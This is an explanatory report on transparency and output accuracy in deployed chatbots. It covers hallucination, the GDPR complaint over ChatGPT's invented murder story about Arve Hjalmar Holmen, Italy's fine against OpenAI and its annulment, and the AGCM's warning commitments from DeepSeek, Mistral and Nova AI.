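# Transparency and output accuracy in deployed chatbots

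## What transparency and accuracy mean for a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries on a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Output accuracy is how often a chatbot's answers are correct, measured on a stated set of questions. Transparency means giving people true and usable information about what the chatbot is, how it behaves, how it reached an answer, what data it uses and how reliable it is. A chatbot can have either one without the other, though people easily confuse them because both bear on whether to trust an answer.

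### How a chatbot produces an answer

Suppose a visitor asks the chatbot on a town library's website, "When do you close today?" The reply depends on several layers of software, which different companies may have built at different times.

The language model is the bottom layer of a chatbot. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as a large set of numbers, its weights, together with code that uses them. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the developer has the model guess the next word in millions of sentences. OpenAI's example is "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Training gradually adjusts the weights to make good guesses more likely. The finished model writes its answers in the same way, one word or piece of a word at a time. Since several continuations are usually plausible,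 the process includes some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

The model produces a likely sentence about closing times without using the library's timetable. Likely sentences are often true, but not always. A plausible statement that is false or that the chatbot's sources do not support is called a hallucination.

In the next stage, post-training, developers reward the model for outputs that people prefer and penalise it for outputs that they do not, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. For mathematics and computer code, they can also reward correctness, because a program can check the result. Correctness is harder to reward for facts such as a small library's opening hours. Someone comparing two answers can see which is clearer and more polite, but has to find the timetable to learn which is true. Developers have also trained many newer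 models to write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the final answer.

A model is only one part of a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Another part is the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually never sees. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a page about Claude's instructions, says the prompt supplies up-to-date information, among other things, and an earlier version gave the current date as the example. The library's chatbot also needs the date to work out which day "today" is.

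If the chatbot has web search, the software can also fetch pages and add their text to the model's input. The answer then depends on those pages as well as on the model's weights, and it can be wrong because a page is out of date or the model misreports it. Finally, the interface displays the answer, perhaps with links, a warning or a feedback button.

The provider develops the AI system behind the library's chatbot, and the deployer, in this case the library, offers it to users. OpenAI is both provider and deployer of ChatGPT. The library knows its own hours and may be able to edit the system prompt, but it probably knows little about the training text. The provider knows about the training text but is unlikely to hear that the library has changed its Saturday hours.

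### Output accuracy

Output accuracy, the share of questions a chatbot answers correctly, is simple to calculate, but choosing the questions is difficult. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework now under revision, advises developers to pair any accuracy measurement with details of the method and a clearly defined test set that represents the conditions of expected use. It adds that they may break the results down by type of data.

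Breaking accuracy down by topic can matter a good deal. Suppose the library's staff test their chatbot on 100 questions, 90 about borrowing rules and 10 about opening hours, and it answers 89 of the first group and 5 of the second correctly. Its overall accuracy is 94 per cent, but the relevant figure for a visitor who wants to know when the doors close is its 50 per cent accuracy on opening hours.

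A single-try score can also overstate how consistently a chatbot answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when the scoring required them to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants in a family. These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a typed question about opening hours does not. Even so, small error rates add up over several questions. If a chatbot is right 97 per cent of the time and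 its errors are independent, a user who asks it four questions has only about an 89 per cent chance of getting four right answers.

Even a perfectly measured accuracy figure for Saturday closing times would describe a group of answers, but a visitor gets only one, and its wording seldom shows whether it is right. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, the philosophers Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report that they asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa* and got 1802 in one answer and 1815 in another. By July the answer was 1502, which is about right. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, but the problem they identified remains. A reader who does not know that Leonardo died in 1519 cannot spot the error from the sentence alone. A chatbot could help by marking its doubtful answers if it is well calibrated, meaning that its expressed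 confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

### Transparency and whom it serves

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that coordinates economic policy, revised it in May 2024, partly to clarify what information developers and operators of AI systems should provide. Under the standard's transparency principle, developers and operators should help people understand a system's capabilities and limitations, and make them aware when they are dealing with AI. "Where feasible and useful", they should plainly explain the data and logic that led to an output. They should also give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it.

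In its commentary on *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the OECD says that transparency does not in general extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone understand a result. It also accepts that explainability can reduce accuracy, because a system simple enough for people to follow may have to ignore variables that matter. This reduction arises when engineers design a model to be explainable, and adding an "AI" label or a complaints address does not change the model's answers.

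For a chatbot, the general duty comes down to six kinds of disclosure.

| Disclosure | At the library | Who gets most use from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A line stating that an AI system writes the replies, and whose model it is | Users |
| Instructions and behaviour | The system prompt, including any rule to answer only from the library's own pages | Researchers, regulators and curious users |
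| Reasoning | The page and the steps behind the closing time | Users who want to check an answer |
| Data | What text trained the model, and what happens to visitors' messages | Regulators, researchers and people whose details are in the data |
| Reliability | Test results on the kinds of question that visitors ask | Users, regulators and any library choosing a chatbot |
| Complaints | A phone number, a report button or an objection form | Users who got a wrong answer and people whom an answer describes |

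A disclosure can tell its audience less than it seems to. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of Claude's core system prompt, which applies in some chats with web search turned off. Someone using web search may therefore be reading instructions that differ from the ones Claude was given. Displayed reasoning informs the user only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer.

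The person described in an answer is easy to forget, since that person may never have opened the chatbot and so never sees its labels and warnings. What helps here is a way to object. OpenAI tells people in certain jurisdictions that they can object to its models' processing of their personal information, through an online portal or by email. They must give enough detail to identify the problem, such as web addresses or examples of the output. OpenAI may turn a request down, for instance where it cannot verify the facts, and it weighs privacy against interests such as freedom of expression. The person can also complain to a data protection authority. (European data protection law has an accuracy principle of its own, which concerns the personal data that organisations hold about people and has nothing to do with scores on a test.)

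Regulators and researchers need information that would be of little use to someone using a library's chatbot, such as how the developer chose its training data and tested its safeguards. Some developers are very open, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers generally know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate the most advanced models.

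### Clear to read, hard to see into

Designers sometimes call a tool transparent when people can use it without noticing it, as an experienced carpenter focuses on the nail and hardly notices the hammer. Heersmink and colleagues argue that chatbots are transparent in this sense, and also in the sense that their sentences take no effort to understand. But the chatbots' data and algorithms stay hidden. Users do not know which texts the model was trained on or why a question produced a particular reply. The philosophers think this combination invites misplaced trust. A fluent, confident reply in the first person resembles the word of a knowledgeable person, and people accept such testimony on fairly little evidence.

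Heersmink and colleagues address the objection that people trust experts even though human minds are opaque too. They reply that a layperson can judge an expert indirectly, by track record, known interests and biases, and what other experts think. Hidden training data makes each of these checks harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody outside the company can tell which subjects the data covers well. Experts cannot fully vouch for a chatbot either, because they also struggle to explain its individual replies. Users can still compare an answer with what they already know or with another source.

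Their argument is philosophical, and they did not measure how much anyone trusted a chatbot. It also concerns ChatGPT and Google's Bard as they were in 2023, when ChatGPT could not search the web. Chatbots that link to their sources have since addressed part of the complaint, though a link to a web page gives no information about the training data. The philosophers also expect conversations to run less smoothly the more often a chatbot reminds people of its limits.

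### One question, four replies

Suppose the library used to close at 5 pm on Saturdays but has closed at 1 pm since September, and its website still has an old page with the 5 pm time. The chatbot could give the visitor any of four replies.

The first reply, "We close at 1 pm today," is correct but opaque. It includes no source and no indication of whether a person or a program wrote it. The visitor arrives at noon and borrows a book, but cannot tell whether the chatbot used the current timetable or was right by luck.

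In an accurate and transparent reply, the chatbot gives the same time, says that it is an AI system, links to the September timetable and adds the front desk's phone number. This is no more accurate than a reply that gives only the time, but the visitor can check it in a few seconds.

A chatbot that is both wrong and opaque might reply, "We close at 5 pm today." On the screen, this looks as trustworthy as the bare "1 pm". The visitor arrives at three and finds the door locked. If the visitor complains on Monday, the staff have no record of where the time came from.

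The last reply is wrong and open. It also gives 5 pm, but it links to the page it used, which is dated last spring. A careful visitor notices the date, looks for a newer timetable or rings the desk, and learns that the library closes at one. A visitor in a hurry ignores the link and still finds the library locked.

An accuracy test would count both 5 pm replies as errors and give no credit for the link. Transparency gives the visitor a chance to catch the mistake, and how good that chance is depends on what the library discloses. A dated source helps the visitor check this particular answer. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes may prompt a visitor to check, but it appears with right and wrong times alike, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart. A researcher might want a full list of the model's training data, but it would not help a visitor check Saturday's hours.

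Staff can also use the link to find the fault. Later answers may improve once they delete the old page, but the improvement comes from the deletion. NIST makes the general point in its framework that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is accurate and to keep track of its accuracy as it changes.

### What young users of a mental health chatbot asked for

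Errors can do serious harm in mental health care, where the stakes are higher than with opening hours. For *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026) held online workshops in Australia between March and August 2025 with 32 people aged 18 to 30. The participants discussed and tried out Mia, a prototype chatbot that the team had first designed for mental health professionals.

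Participants wanted a transparent chatbot to let them inspect its evidence base, follow how it reached its recommendations, and know how it would use and store their data. They wanted an accurate chatbot to interpret their words properly, draw sensible inferences and base its advice on evidence. One participant thought a chatbot without good accuracy would be "pretty worthless". Another doubted that anyone could trust AI completely but still wanted to see that it "bases its answers on reasonable things". Participants liked that Mia laid out its steps from first inference to recommendation, with links to research, because they could then judge its conclusions for themselves.

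The sample was small and consisted of people willing to take part in mental health research, and they tried only one prototype, which the researchers had built. The workshops recorded what participants valued but did not test whether seeing Mia's reasoning helped them catch its mistakes.

Participants disagreed about how far openness should go. Some worried that even a correct forecast of worsening mental health could distress people and drive them away from care. Most thought that withholding such information was disempowering and unethical. They recommended that the chatbot explain its functions, reasoning and data practices when a person first starts using it. Most preferred short replies by default, with more detail for those who ask.

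## ChatGPT and the accuracy rule in European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, places two separate duties on a company whose chatbot handles information about real people: to be open about what it does with the information and to keep it accurate. OpenAI has defended itself on accuracy partly by saying that it is open about ChatGPT's mistakes. A taskforce of European regulators thought in 2024 that this was not enough, and the cases that could settle the question have since ended up in Ireland.

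### Two duties

The GDPR covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable living person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. OpenAI is the controller for ChatGPT.

Article 5(1)(a) requires controllers to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and Articles 12 and 13 add detail. Article 12 requires the information a controller gives people to be concise, easy to find and in plain language. Article 13 lists what the controller must tell people when it collects data from them, including the purpose and the legal basis, which is one of six permitted grounds such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest.

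Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or correct without delay any data that are inaccurate in view of the purposes for which they use them. Much of the dispute over ChatGPT concerns which steps are "reasonable" given technical limits, and which purposes a chatbot serves.

A controller can meet either the transparency duty or the accuracy duty while failing the other. A credit agency might fully explain how it compiles its files and still list a debt that someone paid off years ago. Either failure carries a maximum fine of 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

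### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian who has never held public office and whom nobody has ever accused of a crime. He asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The privacy organisation noyb (2025), a non-profit in Vienna, reproduced the answer in a complaint that it filed on his behalf with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, on 20 March 2025. (Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR.)

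According to ChatGPT, Holmen was the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to the same response, a court had convicted him of murdering them and trying to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison, the maximum in Norway.

None of this happened. But Holmen is from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb describes the age gap between them as "eerily similar" to the one in the story. These details show anyone who knows him that the answer is about him and not a namesake, and make the rest easier to believe. A test that scored each claim separately would give ChatGPT some credit for the answer. Holmen feared what would happen if the story spread in his home town.

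noyb argued in the complaint that OpenAI had breached Article 5(1)(d) because the output was false and OpenAI had not taken every reasonable step to ensure accuracy. It also quoted OpenAI's own warnings, including that output "may not always be accurate" and may in some situations misdescribe real people. OpenAI offers these warnings as information for users, but noyb treated them as an admission that the model cannot comply with the law. On that view, a disclaimer cannot cure a false statement, because the duty concerns the data themselves, which the disclaimer does not change.

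The argument is incomplete because a company can admit to some errors without admitting that it neglected a reasonable precaution, and noyb's summary of the accuracy duty omits the reference to the purposes for which data are processed. To win, noyb would have to show what OpenAI could reasonably have done, such as having ChatGPT decline to write biographies of people it had no reliable information about.

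Holmen had written to OpenAI before complaining and, according to noyb, received only a "template-answer". noyb acknowledged that OpenAI had since released a model that searches the web, which might make the story less likely to come up again. But the original conversation remained. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) until its answers about Holmen were accurate. It also asked for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data and suggested a fine.

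noyb also contested which country's regulator should handle the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with its main European establishment in one country deals with that country's regulator as lead authority in cross-border cases. OpenAI's establishment is in Dublin. noyb argued that the Dublin office had no real say over the language model, citing a LinkedIn search that found 22 employees, mostly in sales and customer roles. It wanted the case to stay in Norway and accused the Irish regulator of offering companies "protection by inaction". The case went to Ireland anyway. The Irish Data Protection Commission was handling it in mid-October 2026, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026).

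Jansen also asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data, since the accuracy duty applies only to personal data. On Jansen's analysis, that depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The duty would not apply to a user's short story with a real name in it, but this seems unlikely to help OpenAI here, because Holmen asked a factual question and got an answer in the style of an encyclopaedia.

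### The taskforce's view of warnings

Several national regulators opened investigations into ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. That April, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set up a ChatGPT taskforce to coordinate the investigations. The Board published the taskforce's report on 24 May 2024.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, later reviewed the taskforce's reasoning on accuracy in its decision fining OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The taskforce accepted much of OpenAI's position, namely that the company processes the data to train a language model, not necessarily to supply accurate information, and that the model's probabilistic method can produce biased results. But the taskforce reasoned that users are likely to take ChatGPT's output as true, whether or not it is. OpenAI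 should therefore explain how the system generates text and how limited its reliability is, and warn explicitly that a well-formed sentence may still be misleading.

The taskforce placed that explanation under the transparency principle. It considered such measures useful for preventing misunderstandings but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (report quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024).

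This seems right, mainly because the two duties protect different people. A warning is meant for the chatbot's user. Consumer law, under which Italy's competition authority has since pursued other chatbot companies over their hallucination warnings, also protects that user. Holmen is concerned about what his neighbours read about him. If one of them asks ChatGPT about him, a general warning won't help them tell that the murder is invented but the reference to Trondheim is accurate.

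The taskforce's view carried limited legal weight. TechRadar's *EU ChatGPT Taskforce* noted that the views in the taskforce's report were preliminary and did not prejudge any national authority's analysis. The view would bind OpenAI only if a regulator adopted it in a decision, and the Italian authority was the obvious candidate.

### From the Italian ban to the fine

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and it may also have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation that quickly went beyond the bug. On 30 March it issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Among its reasons were that OpenAI had not properly told people about its use of their data and that ChatGPT's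 information did not always match the facts.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it trained its models on their data, and link to the notice where new users would see it before signing up. It also had to give people a tool for getting false statements about themselves corrected or, if correction was technically impossible, getting their data deleted.

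OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had published the notice and moved the link. It said it was still researching correction and that people could meanwhile use an email address or a form. A company can write a privacy notice in a fortnight, but nobody can correct a language model's output about one man in Trondheim by editing a line in its weights, because the weights contain no separate line about him.

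The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024 and reached its decision that November. One charge, over children's consent to data processing, failed.

| Charge | GDPR articles | Outcome in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting the March 2023 data breach to the Garante | 33 | Breach |
| Not identifying a legal basis for training before processing began | 5(2), 6 | Breach |
| Inadequate information about the use of personal data | 5(1)(a), 12, 13 | Breach |
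| No age checks | 24, 25(1) | Breach |
| Not carrying out the information campaign as ordered | 83(5)(e) | Breach |
| Inaccurate output about people | 5(1)(d) | No decision; file sent to Ireland |

The Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros for the five breaches and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in Italian newspapers and online.

On transparency, OpenAI told the Garante that since 2016 it had published more than 170 posts, research papers and notices about AI and its models, several of which described training on public internet data. The Garante could not see why ordinary people would look for technical papers, especially people who had never used ChatGPT and did not know that OpenAI had their data. OpenAI also argued that it had not expected ChatGPT to become so popular. The Garante counted this against the company, because the more specialised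 OpenAI's early work was, the less likely an average person was to have read about it.

The privacy policy was only in English, and new users could not read it before entering their details. It mentioned using data to "improve" the services and to "conduct research". The Garante held that nobody would understand from this that their conversations might help train a language model. A policy can be accurate and still not be transparent if the people concerned cannot find it or cannot tell what it means for them.

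In its defence on accuracy, OpenAI said that it had warned users since the launch, in a pop-up window and elsewhere, that ChatGPT could be wrong, and that it had published the results of its own tests. It cited a study from November 2023 in which its models had the lowest hallucination rate among the main competitors. It said that it accepted requests for correction and dealt with them by further training where possible, or else by a filter that kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. It also argued that no one can make a language model 100 per cent accurate, and said that it worked on accuracy to make ChatGPT more useful, not because people should rely on it as an accurate source.

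The warnings and the published tests are transparency measures, which the taskforce had already found insufficient. A low hallucination rate is to OpenAI's credit but does little for a person who is the subject of a false answer. Corrections and filters come closest to what Article 5(1)(d) requires, but they mostly apply after somebody complains, and a person who never uses ChatGPT may have no reason to complain. A filter also replaces a false answer with no answer. That may suit a private individual such as Holmen, but it would be a poor outcome for a politician or a tradesman who wants people to find correct information.

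The Garante did not rule on any of this. It described the legal question as far from resolved and OpenAI's measures as work in progress. It therefore considered any breach to be ongoing on 15 February 2024, when OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its recognised establishment in the EU. The Garante concluded that it no longer had the power to decide this charge, so it sent the file to the Irish data protection authority. It kept the other five charges because it considered those breaches to have ended before that date.

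### The Rome judgment

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled it on 18 March 2026. The judgment lists the same five breaches as the table. Accuracy is not among them because the Garante had never ruled on it.

The court accepted OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante lacked the power to decide the case, and did not rule on the others. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, if a company sets up its main European establishment while a regulator is still investigating it, the case moves to the regulator of the country where the establishment is. The Garante had read the opinion as applying only to continuing breaches. The judge pointed out that the opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches, which implies that it covers others too. The test was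 whether a regulator had already issued a final decision, and in February 2024 the Garante was still nine months away from issuing one.

The judge also had a practical objection. If a regulator's powers depended on whether a breach had ended, the regulator would have to examine the substance of a case to find out whether it could hear the case at all. Two regulators could then end up with parts of the same case, as happened here. On the court's reasoning, the whole file should have gone to Ireland in February 2024.

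OpenAI's sixth ground challenged the transparency findings. The court did not examine it, so the judgment leaves open whether the privacy policy of March 2023 broke the law. Citing the annulment as evidence that OpenAI was transparent enough would therefore be wrong, as would citing the fine as an established breach. The law firm ADVANT Nctm concluded in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the allegations remain intact and will presumably pass to the Irish regulator.

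After the judgment, the Garante removed the decision from its website, describing the removal as temporary. When the Cross-Border Data Forum published *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* in March 2026, the court had not released its reasons and the Garante had not yet assessed whether to appeal. The commentary called the annulled decision the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over ChatGPT's launch period. It found the breaches hard to dispute on the merits and credited the Garante's emergency order with getting OpenAI to introduce a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks. The order improved OpenAI's transparency without a fine but did much less for accuracy.

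Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now responsible for both the accuracy question and the Holmen complaint. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Commission's report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none devoted to accuracy. This is weak evidence about the Holmen case, because the report covers voluntary talks with companies before they launch products, which the Commission keeps separate from its formal inquiries.

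### The UK approach

The UK kept the GDPR's accuracy principle when it left the EU, but its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has put more emphasis on the principle's wording about purposes. The ICO's guidance on AI distinguishes legal accuracy, which is the duty to keep personal data correct and, where necessary, up to date, from statistical accuracy, which means output accuracy. A system can comply with the law without being right every time. If it produces a guess about someone, the organisation should record it as a guess, not a fact.

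In a 2024 consultation on generative AI, the ICO added that the statistical accuracy a system needs depends on what people will use it for. A model that summarises customers' complaints must do so accurately because staff will act on the summaries, but a model that helps game designers think up storylines need not produce true statements.

This is sensible and easy to apply to a tool with one purpose, but ChatGPT has many. A user can ask it for a crime story with an invented murderer and, a minute later, ask "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", so someone has to decide which purpose counts.

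If the provider defines the purpose of the processing, the accuracy standard can be very low. OpenAI told the Garante that people should not rely on ChatGPT as an accurate source, and under this approach a company could reduce its accuracy duty by writing a stronger disclaimer. If the purpose is whatever most users have in mind, the standard is high for every use, because the taskforce expected users to take the output as true. That would unreasonably hold even a fairy tale to the same standard as a credit file.

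The better solution is to judge the purpose request by request. "Who is this man?" is a request for facts, unlike "write me a story". This approach fits the wording of Article 5(1)(d) and draws much the same line as Jansen's distinction between statements that appear factual and those that appear fictional. Some cases are still awkward, such as a mock biography of a real neighbour that someone copies into a group chat without the instruction that produced it. The ICO anticipated part of this difficulty. It expects companies that offer generative AI to the public to make sure people do not use it for purposes for which it is not accurate enough, for instance by explaining its reliability, labelling its output and monitoring its use. Most of these measures are forms of transparency, so the UK approach relies more on transparency than the taskforce did.

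Because the two kinds of accuracy are separate, a high test score does not make a false statement about a particular person, such as Holmen, accurate. If a chatbot answered a million questions about named people and got 99.9 per cent of them right, it would still give a thousand false answers about people, each of whom has the same rights under the GDPR. The score is relevant to whether the provider took reasonable steps. A company would find it hard to argue that it had done so if its chatbot invented criminal records ten times as often as its rivals' did.

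### The accuracy paradox

Some legal scholars think regulators already pay too much attention to accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) list data protection authorities that treat it as a main remedy for hallucination, including the ICO and those of Belgium and Sweden. They accept that greater accuracy reduces factual errors, but warn that concentrating on accuracy to reduce hallucination can worsen existing harms or create new ones, which they call the accuracy paradox.

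Li and colleagues start their argument from a broad definition of hallucination. Besides factual errors, they count invented references, flattery, oversimplification and answers that suggest a consensus where experts disagree. A chatbot could do well on a test of facts and still do all of these things. For example, an answer that gives only one side of an unresolved dispute may contain no false sentences.

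As a chatbot's answers look more authoritative, users trust them more and check them less. Users are then less likely to catch the remaining errors, so a more accurate chatbot may leave them more exposed when it is wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that regulators should combine accuracy with other safeguards, such as having chatbots express uncertainty and letting users see how an answer was produced.

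The argument that a more accurate chatbot can leave people worse off by making them too trusting is conceptual, and a simple calculation gives some reason to doubt it. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its users catch half of the errors, so 5 get through. A new version gets only 2 answers in 100 wrong, but its users are so impressed that they stop checking. Only 2 errors now get through, so people are better off even though their trust is completely uncritical. For the new version to let more errors through in this example, users would have to have caught more than 80 per cent of the old version's errors, which is a lot to expect of people reading fluent text on subjects they do not know.

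The calculation assumes that people keep asking the same number of questions about the same things, and the paradox has real force when they don't. If users of the better version ask three times as many questions, 6 errors get through instead of 5. If they move on from recipes to medicines, each error may also do more damage. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, too. ChatGPT's story about Holmen was dangerous because it included correct details. If it had put him in the wrong city with two daughters, anyone who knew him would have dismissed it.

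The paradox, however, concerns people who use chatbots and trust them too much. Holmen complained about what a chatbot told him about himself, but most people about whom a chatbot makes false statements would not be part of the conversation. Better-informed users would help them somewhat, but they depend mainly on the chatbot not making the false statements at all. The GDPR also requires transparency as well as accuracy, and the taskforce's point was that a company cannot meet one duty by meeting the other.

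## Italy's hallucination warnings for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI

Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), thought some chatbot companies were not warning users enough about their chatbots' mistakes. European privacy regulators had a different concern about ChatGPT. They thought such warnings did not make up for false statements about people. The AGCM also enforces consumer law and is separate from the Garante, which fined OpenAI. Between April and June 2025, the AGCM opened cases against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company; Mistral, a French one; and Scaleup, a Turkish company whose app Nova AI gives access to other companies' chatbots. All three promised clearer warnings. The AGCM closed the cases without finding that any of them had broken the law, as it announced in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination"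 risks* (2026).

### Why a missing warning could be unfair

Articles 20 to 22 of Italy's Consumer Code prohibit unfair commercial practices, which include leaving out information that consumers need. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has held that a practice is unfair if it could lead an average consumer to make a commercial decision they might not otherwise have made. An average consumer means someone who is normally informed and reasonably careful. DeepSeek's lawyers quoted this ruling in the company's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the form setting out its commitments.

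In the notice that opened the DeepSeek case, AGCM argued that users make a commercial decision even though the chatbot is free, because they choose DeepSeek over its competitors. If nobody tells them that it can invent things, they choose it in the mistaken belief that they can fully rely on its answers. They may then base further decisions on those answers, and since people can ask DeepSeek about almost anything, some of these will concern their health, money or legal rights.

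The authority cited earlier Italian rulings to show that the law can apply when no money changes hands. In 2019 an administrative court held that the law protects a consumer's decision even without an exchange of goods for a price. In another judgment that year, the same court considered it irrelevant that a service was free, because the company's messages could still "hook" the consumer.

A warning about hallucinations might affect whether someone asks a chatbot about a rash, or whether they call a doctor afterwards. It seems less likely to help them choose between DeepSeek and a competitor, because all large language models hallucinate and similar warnings on all of them wouldn't show which is more accurate. To compare chatbots, consumers would need error rates measured on the same questions, and none of the three companies promised to publish any.

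### "For reference only"

When the authority's staff examined DeepSeek's website in March 2025, the only notice they found in the chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only". It was in English even when the conversation was in Italian. The home, sign-up and log-in pages had no warning about false answers.

AGCM considered the notice too generic. It did not mention errors, and an average consumer would not understand from it that the chatbot might make something up. In English, "reference" can even suggest reliability, as in "reference book". The authority accused DeepSeek of not giving users "sufficiently clear, immediate and intelligible" warnings, in the translation in Reuters' *Italy regulator probes DeepSeek over false information risks* (2025).

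DeepSeek's terms of use were much more explicit, stating that outputs "may contain errors or omissions" and that users should not treat them as professional advice. But the terms were only in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page and click a link to reach them. The authority did not accept that a document most people would never open could make up for a vague notice on the screen. The Garante had taken a similar view of OpenAI's technical papers.

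DeepSeek replied that its users already had enough information. According to the decision (AGCM, 2025), the company pointed out that it also placed a notice inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. That notice was "This response is AI generated, for reference only", so it had the same weakness as the one in the chat window. DeepSeek also argued that no company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations. The charge was that it had not told people about its errors, so this argument does not answer it, though it would be a reasonable defence against a charge of making them.

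Mistral argued that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate, according to AGCM's (2026) decision on the company's chatbot, Le Chat. It also said that its help centre had a page on the subject, that a pop-up led new users to its terms, and that Le Chat's answers generally advised people to check them where necessary. Mistral denied that Italian consumer law applied before 29 May 2025, when it began promoting Le Chat in Italy through the telecoms company Iliad.

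Because the authority accepted Mistral's promises, it did not rule on these points. The common-knowledge defence is hard for a company to make while people continue to act on invented answers. But if users already know that chatbots make mistakes, a banner telling them so may not add much.

### What the companies promised

Under Article 27(7) of the Consumer Code, the authority can make a company's commitments binding and close the case without deciding whether there was an infringement. The closures therefore do not establish whether the old notices were lawful. If a company breaks its commitments, the authority can reopen the case and fine it between 10,000 and 10 million euros. For repeated breaches, it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days.

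The trade publication PPC Land (2026) translated the new warnings and described the Nova AI commitments in detail. The main terms follow in English translation.

| Service | Permanent warning in the chat window | Other places for warnings or terms | Date accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "AI-generated content. Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies" | Warning on the sign-up page and inside medical, legal and financial answers | 16 December 2025 |
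| Le Chat | Web: "Le Chat may make errors. Check the responses. Learn more". App: "Possible errors in responses. Learn more" | Links to the terms on sign-up and log-in pages, in the web chat menu and in app stores | 17 February 2026 |
| Nova AI | "AI responses may not be accurate. Make sure to verify the information is correct" | Warning on the sign-up page | 21 April 2026 |

DeepSeek's banner appears in Italian whenever the user writes in Italian, wherever they are. It links to an Italian version of the terms, which DeepSeek shows by default to anyone with an Italian IP address. On the sign-up page, the warning comes before the "Register" button. AGCM thought the new wording more effective than "for reference only" because it tells users to check, includes the word "always" and mentions inaccuracies.

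By that standard, the warning in Mistral's app is weaker than the one on its website. Mistral shortened it to fit a phone screen and dropped the instruction to check the answers. The longer explanation is in the Italian terms, where Mistral advises users not to treat Le Chat as their only source of truth or as a substitute for a lawyer, tax adviser or doctor. Mistral also promised to translate its whole website within four months.

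Nova AI had an additional problem because it mainly deploys other companies' models, including OpenAI's and Google's. The authority thought users might not realise this and might believe that Nova AI combined several chatbots' answers into a better one. Users who thought that several models had cross-checked an answer would have a reason to trust it more. Scaleup cannot retrain the models, but it agreed to explain that the app is a single interface to separate models and does not process their replies.

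DeepSeek was the only company of the three to promise fewer errors as well as better warnings. The promise has several parts:

- DeepSeek would filter low-quality text out of its training data.
- It would use specially written questions and answers, and a reward system that penalises hallucinations, in later training.
- The chatbot would have access to live web search and give priority to authoritative sources.
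- Staff would attend workshops on Italian consumer law.

Some of these measures were not new, as DeepSeek used the past tense in its form to describe building the question-and-answer pairs, improving the reward system and adding web search. It named four kinds of hallucination it wanted to reduce (search, rewriting, legal and behavioural) but did not define them.

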